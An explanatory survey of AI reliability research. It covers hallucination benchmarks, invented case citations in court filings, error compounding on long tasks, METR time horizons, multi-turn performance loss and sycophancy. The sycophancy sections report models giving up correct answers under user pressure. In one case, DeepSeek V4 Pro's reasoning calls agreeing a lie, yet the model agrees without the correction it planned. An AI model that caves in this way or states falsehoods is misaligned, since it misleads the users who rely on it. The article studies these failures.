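The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, and refusals and partial answers add nothing. A model therefore gets 0 if it declines every question or is right and wrong equally often. The penalty for wrong answers is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose. A hospital or a law firm would probably want a higher threshold.

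The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero on the benchmark in November 2025, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13. Models could reach similar scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the ranking of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate and that of OpenAI's and xAI's models to accuracy.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The new version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis runs each one once, without giving the model tools. Some of the questions are public, so developers may have trained on them. If they had, models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones, but across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

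In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the net score with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The rest of the answers follow approximately from the published figures:

| Result | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
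| Declined or partial | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 can answer more of the questions, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A user who checks every answer anyway might still prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is clearly safer on this kind of question for a user who can't check.

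Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does have the best net score. Its hallucination rate has been reported as 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis puts it at 11%. The lower number may be Argon's, or it may be a share of all questions, of which Carbon answered roughly 5% wrongly. Despite its low hallucination rate, Argon is not among the top three on the net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

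An extreme rate can also be a mistake in the data. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy, and The Decoder had reported a net score of 4.8 for this model. That would mean it answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, which is hard to believe of a leading model. By April the lowest listed rate was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, and the best accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The best results in November were better on both measures even though the questions had become harder, so the improvement is real, but no single model has the best result on both.

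Developers have some reason to care about these figures, because Artificial Analysis includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Unlike most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, the index gives a model some credit for declining to answer instead of guessing.

### Invented citations in court

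The best-known count of hallucinations outside the laboratory comes from court cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists legal decisions that deal with material an AI system made up, usually citations of cases that do not exist. A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database counts decisions, each of which may concern several false citations, and it omits any fake that no court noticed.

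As of its 10 October 2026 update, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that downloaded the data two days later. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them decided that year. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported an eightfold increase in a year.

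The pace has since levelled off. A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), listed 1,545 cases on 4 June. It grew by about five cases a day both between late December and June and from June to October. These rates are based on when Charlotin added the cases, and the filings may be months older.

None of this shows that models have become worse, because nobody knows how many court filings people now write with AI. If that number grew tenfold while the share with an invented citation fell by half, the count would still rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, so they probably catch a larger share than they did in 2023. The database also can't be used to compare models, because most entries don't identify the model involved, according to an analysis of the incidents up to December 2025 published by Social Science Space.

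The count also depends on people, because a model's invented case reaches the database only if someone files it without looking it up. Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP that too many attorneys still do not understand the technology's limits, and that time pressure makes the problem worse. People representing themselves account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). She expects that many of them depend on free or cheap AI tools, so their filings may be weak evidence of what the strongest models do.

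Invented citations are the most common type of error in the database, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They are also the easiest to detect, because a search for the case finds nothing. It takes longer to discover that a real case was cited for something it never decided, because somebody has to read the judgment. HalluHard's results suggest that models with web search misrepresent real sources far more often than they invent them, so the number of court decisions identifying errors could fall while many errors go unnoticed.

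## How errors build up over long reasoning and long tasks

In a long calculation or programming task, each step builds on earlier ones, so a single wrong step can spoil the whole result. The chance of at least one such error grows with the length of the task. By contrast, a lawyer who gets ten citations from a chatbot can check them one by one, and a false one doesn't affect the other nine.

### The compounding formula

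Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to a chosen level, s:

n = ln s / ln p

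| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Half of all runs therefore fail by about step 69 at 99% accuracy, and by about step 693 at 99.9%.

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. Progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

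The formula is inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. Steps can differ in difficulty. If a task has 99 trivial steps and one that the model gets right half the time, the model's success rate on the task is 50%, and another hundred trivial steps would hardly change that. Models can also correct their errors. A model with 99% accuracy per step that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step. Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case accuracy falls during the task and long runs fail sooner than the formula predicts.

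### Following a plan that somebody else made

A model can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, chooses a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the last possibility, because they give the model both the knowledge and the plan. They supply the knowledge as a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. They supply the plan by naming a word in each turn, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

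Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that point until turn 69. Reaching it by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn at most, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen after its near-perfect start.

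The growing length of the conversation could explain part of the decline. Song and colleagues review evidence that earlier information disrupts the retrieval of newer updates far more in language models than in people, which could matter in a task where every total replaces the last. To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

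With an error-free history, length alone made the smaller models less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers inserted into the history, the more new errors all the models made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it results from pretraining, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

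Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may also have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern of earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their previous total was less effective. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting old turns worked well because the task needs only the latest total. A coding agent can't delete its history as freely because it may need its earlier decisions.

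Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Without written steps, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the compounding formula held, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. These are results for 2025 models on an artificial task, and a model can do the addition partly in parallel, so the figures are a poor guide to how long a model can work on real software.

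Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on the researchers' own reading of the failures. Unlike the controlled experiment, these transcripts can't rule out that an agent repeated a failed action because it had no better idea.

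An earlier answer can also affect a later one even when it isn't a mistake. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how the second changed. Switching the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

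Some of this shift is reasonable, since someone who has called chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But logic can't be the only cause, because the direction of the shift varied between models given the same questions. In one version of Qwen3, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12% of pairs when the system prompt asked the model to act as a survey respondent, and for 81% when it asked the model to act as a helpful assistant. Armstrong traced most of the shift to a single pattern in each model's internal activity, shared across topics. Removing that pattern eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. The experiment used inserted answers and switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would protect a model from this effect, as it did from errors in the running-total task.

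### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. The paper treated these results as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

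Critics objected that the Tower of Hanoi test required the models to print every move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several of them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This test was preliminary, and the models could have memorised the program, which is a standard textbook exercise. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move follows from a simple rule.

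The Apple researchers replied that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and with 10 disks it came within the first 100 or so. This answers the objection about output limits well, at least for puzzles of this size. It is weaker evidence of a failure to reason, because a model that uses the right method but occasionally makes a mistake would also go wrong early. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all runs would fail by move 69, which is 7% of the way through the solution for 10 disks.

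Another objection concerned River Crossing, in which the model must get a group across a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested both puzzles, points out that the Apple experiments included River Crossing problems with no solution. A model's failure on these problems can't be used to judge its reasoning.

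The running-total experiment supports the view that many of the Tower of Hanoi failures were mistakes in execution. The researchers gave the models the whole plan, and the models still failed as the task grew longer, though reasoning models got much further. But adding numbers is simpler than tracking disks on three pegs, so the experiment can't show that every failure in the Apple study had this cause. Either way, someone who needs the full list of moves is better off asking the model for a program and running it.

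### Whether long failures are consistent

If a model fails a task, running it again may help or may produce the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which happens by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer over many attempts, and variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

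Two hypothetical programming agents each write code that fails 10% of its checks. The first agent fails the same one of ten checks on every attempt. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0%. The second agent fails each check at random on one attempt in ten. Its average score on each check is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its incoherence is 90%. Retrying would probably fix any given failure by the second agent, but it would never fix the first agent's failure.

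Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Models tend to write more about harder questions, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question or task. They split the attempts at each science question into halves by length of reasoning, and those at each programming task by number of actions. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the errors in the longer half, although average accuracy was about the same in both.

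When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so asking a model to think longer does not necessarily make it erratic. A long attempt within a fixed budget may mean the model wandered between approaches, whereas a larger budget may give it room to correct errors. The study did not test these explanations.

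In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as model size increased, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is practical for exam questions but much less so for agents taking actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

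### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one command might be trivial and another might settle the design of a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured this way, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the person's working time, and METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

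METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks and estimates the human time for the rest. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

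In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, so a model's estimates from before and after that date can differ. On the new set, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

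The 12-hour figure was already uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models now complete nearly all the tasks in the test.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

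METR warns against reading a time horizon as the length of any job that AI can do. It measures task length by how long professionals take when they are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. The tasks it uses are self-contained and have a clear test of success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

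### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

METR's figures can show whether models fail at a constant rate on long tasks. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, as in the table of steps above. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. A constant failure rate per minute of human work would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

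The formula overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. For a 27-minute task, it predicts 94% success instead of 80%. For a 20-hour task, it predicts about 6%, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 30%, though few tasks were available to check the curve at that length. GPT-5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports METR's figure as 25 minutes.

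Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, can't explain the gap. It would make failures more frequent late in a task and bring the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon than the formula predicts, so some other effect must outweigh it.

The most likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A constant failure rate would produce mixed results on most of them. Even a modest share of impossible tasks has a large effect. Suppose Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks of each length and failed at a constant rate on the others. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, which matches METR's estimate. Other combinations would fit too, so the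 match shows only that differences between tasks are large enough to explain the gap.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon lies near the end of that range, where a small change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. On longer tasks, error correction may keep success from falling as fast as the formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

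The same pattern appears in actual research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If failures occur at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. The October figure would then fall from 46% to 21%, well below the 35% OpenAI estimated. The kind of task mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks when monitoring a training run, but only 25% when writing code to run models for users.

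In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of their 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, months after METR had measured horizons of 12 hours and more. Some of that gap may come from how the tasks are timed, because a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take METR's newcomers much longer. But METR also found that agents do worse on messy work, which supports Naam's criticism, so a 12-hour horizon is a poor basis for giving a model 12 hours of someone's ordinary work.

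## How models lose track over a conversation

People often start talking to a chatbot before they know exactly what they want, then add details over several messages. The model has to combine those messages and revise its earlier answers when a new detail makes them wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, by contrast, the model had the whole task from the start.

### Splitting one instruction into several messages

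In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. The instructions covered Python programming, database queries, commands to other software, school arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The user then reveals in separate messages that Jay is fighting his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, with at most one piece per turn (a user's message and the model's reply).

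Fifteen models were run ten times on each instruction in three versions: the original text, a single message listing all the pieces, and the pieces spread over several turns. Scores on the single list averaged 95% of those on the original, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several turns cut scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic.

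The scoring favoured the version split across messages. A model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt (Laban et al., 2026). ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, named it one of its outstanding papers (ICLR, 2026).

The two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did worse even when an instruction was split into just two parts, though these instructions were more complex than average. Translation was unaffected. Each message added two more sentences to translate, and the models could translate them without changing what they had already written. Models seem to struggle when a new piece of information changes the whole answer.

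### Good runs and bad runs

A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to do some tasks, or that it now does them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures for each instruction from the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They illustrate the difference with a model whose average score on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. When the instructions are complete, the model always solves nine and never solves the tenth. If it now always solves six and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

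When instructions were split across turns, most of the loss was in reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 in good runs and 70 in bad runs with complete instructions, but 71 and 20 with split ones. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when they received everything at once, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the instruction was split.

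However, aptitude is a generous measure. On tasks marked only right or wrong, two successes in ten runs earn the maximum aptitude score, so a model could drop from nine successes to two without its score changing.

Making the models' word choices less random did not solve the problem. Even at the least random setting, good and bad runs on split instructions differed by about 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

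### An early guess that survives

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to answering too soon. In programming and arithmetic, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so part of this difference may come from the kinds of problem they tend to attempt early.

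The snowball problem shows how an early answer could lead to a later mistake. In this invented example, the user has told the model that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but hasn't yet mentioned melting. The model answers 3 hours. When the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model adjusts its first answer. It calculates that 24 snowballs will melt in 3 hours and that replacing them will take another 1.2 hours, so it answers 4.2 hours. But snowballs also melt during the extra time. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. The problem is easy, and a model that started again from the four facts would probably have solved it.

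Correct answers also contain traces of earlier attempts. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from complete instructions. The invented references that models repeated in later turns of HalluHard may have a similar cause.

Written reasoning protected Qwen3 models from their own past errors in the running-total task, but the two reasoning models in this study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Each message in the running-total task contained everything needed for the next step, but here reasoning could not supply facts the user hadn't mentioned yet. The reasoning models' replies were also a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

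*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misjudge what the user intends, rather than lacking capability. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the slight fall in aptitude also suggests that the models can still do most of the tasks.

If the main problem is answering too soon, training should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for holding back when they lacked information, which raised scores on split instructions from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a rise from 44.7% to 71.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In tests by Laban and colleagues, warning a model in the system prompt that the user might gradually reveal the task added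 only about one percentage point.

Newer commercial models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest in early 2026 in which Laban's team found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. According to The Decoder, the retest compared split instructions with the single list, while the 39% was measured against the original instruction. Measured against the list, the 2025 loss was about 36%.

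All these figures depend on a simulated user. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies a similar method to models that retrieve documents, publishes its instructions for this role, which describe a user who is "inherently lazy", gives short answers and isn't proactive. Laban expects larger losses with real people, who may change their minds halfway through. But real people can also object when an answer ignores the melting snow, which this simulated user wasn't instructed to do.

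### Restating the task or starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating information within a conversation. In one, the user restated all of it in a final message. In the other, the user repeated everything revealed so far in each message. The scores below are averages over programming, database queries, software commands and arithmetic.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
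|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread over turns, then restated in full | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Spread over turns, with repeats in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the task at the end recovered about half of the loss. Repeating earlier pieces in every message recovered about a third for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o. Starting a new conversation with all the pieces, which is equivalent to the second row, recovers more than nine tenths.

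GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the full restatement than with the single list, although the two contain the same information and the model also got credit for any correct answer earlier in the restatement conversation. The most plausible reason is that its old attempts were still in its context window. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. The table supports that advice only indirectly, because the researchers supplied the complete list themselves. A model that has already lost track could leave something out of its summary or include one of its own assumptions, so the summary is worth reading before pasting.

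### Why more text can make answers worse

Length does not explain the losses on split instructions, since most of those conversations fitted into 8,000 tokens and none needed more than 20,000. But long contexts also cause problems. A model draws on earlier text through attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If a relevant token gets 100 times the weight of any other, it gets about 9% of the total among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.1% among 100,000. Real models do much better than this because they perform many such calculations at once and learn to concentrate the weights far more sharply. Still, a longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the right one, such as an earlier draft of the same contract, and these are harder to ignore than unrelated text.

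How well models use information also depends on its position. In 2023, researchers described models as "lost in the middle" because they used information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in between. Models have changed a lot since then, but Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern across the turns of a conversation. In their summarising task, the user supplied new documents in each message. After two turns, the models cited documents from both messages about equally. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest message and 8% each to documents from the second and third. The stronger models showed less of this imbalance.

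An instruction given partway through a conversation may therefore be more likely to be overlooked than the opening request. This matters for AI agents, whose own commands and results fill the context window during a long run. An agent that gives more weight to recent results than to its assigned task could gradually depart from its goal, a failure called goal drift. The citation figures are only indirect evidence of goal drift, because a model that neglects some documents may still be pursuing the right goal.

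*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog survey from March, compared million-token models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and rated only Claude Opus 4.6 as still highly reliable at that length. The software around the model also matters. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, built a coding agent with its own system for managing context and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.6. Their agent scored higher on OOLONG, a long-context test, at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. They were testing their own product, and Anthropic has since released newer models, so these results are at best a rough guide to current performance.

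### Giving way to the user

In the split-instruction experiments, models kept earlier answers that they should have revised. Models can also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. This needs a different remedy, since training a model to revise its answers more readily might also make it more sycophantic.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models resist a mistaken user. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who was sure of being right and challenged the model for up to 25 turns. Each challenge was a single sentence that responded to the model's last reply with a new argument. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false assumption about a fact, and half asked for advice based on a stereotype. Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, and counted a collapse only if the model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its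 own voice. A human labelled 100 of the replies and agreed with Sonnet 5 on 88% of them.

| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The results for Sonnet 5 may be biased because it judged itself. The figures for false facts also include questions on which the model never gave the correct position, which made up 2% to 8% of the questions, depending on the model. With those subtracted, GPT-5.6 Terra still gave up a correct position on 63 of 100 questions.

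Each conversation ends at the first collapse, so these percentages can only rise with time, and the rise doesn't show that resistance weakens. GPT-5.6 Terra had held its answer on 75 factual questions after turn 5, and it gave way on 20 of them within the next five turns, but it gave way on only 7 of the 42 that remained after turn 20. It looks as though the model gave up its weakest answers early but could still give way at each later challenge. Even so, a five-turn test would have missed more than half of its collapses.

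In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it held to this for several turns before agreeing with the user at turn 12. In its written reasoning for that turn, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its answer. Among the cases of models giving in that Tang and colleagues could examine, the reasoning contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and type of question. In those cases the model had not simply lost the fact, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced the answer.

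The model gave a weaker reply after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. The user's skill also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the challenges were written in response to its replies, compared with 20% when they followed a fixed script.

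### What a rate of changed answers mixes together

Many tests of sycophancy challenge the model once and report how often it changes its answer. Suppose two models each change 20 of 100 answers. The first corrects 18 wrong answers and makes 2 right answers wrong, while the second corrects 2 and makes 18 wrong. Both change 20% of their answers, but the first ends up with 16 more correct answers and the second with 16 fewer.

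Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these cases using about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven models. Each exchange contained a question, the model's answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. They then ran the same exchanges without the user's line and subtracted the rate of changed answers in those runs from the rate with the line. This kept them from counting changes that models make without any pressure as sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made such changes up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems.

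The arithmetic problems had known answers, so Huang and Zhang could check whether the models moved toward or away from the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without a challenge, but under four of the six politely worded challenges it did so in 70% to 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Haiku gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Judged only by how often they changed their answers, both models would have seemed sycophantic, though Sonnet 4.6 was mostly doing what a user should want.

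Uncertainty accounts for some of the remaining changes. Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang asked the models 21 times for a verdict on each of 240 moral dilemmas. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on dilemmas where a model's verdicts had varied than on those where they had all agreed. A changed answer matters less when the model had no settled view to begin with. But the models' verdicts had been unanimous on so many dilemmas that these still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

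The wording of the challenge also changed which models looked worst. GPT-5 mini moved most, by 38 points, when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points when the user questioned its answer without offering another. Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across the models, the rankings for these two challenges were almost unrelated, so users can't predict from a single sycophancy score how a model will respond to a different kind of disagreement.

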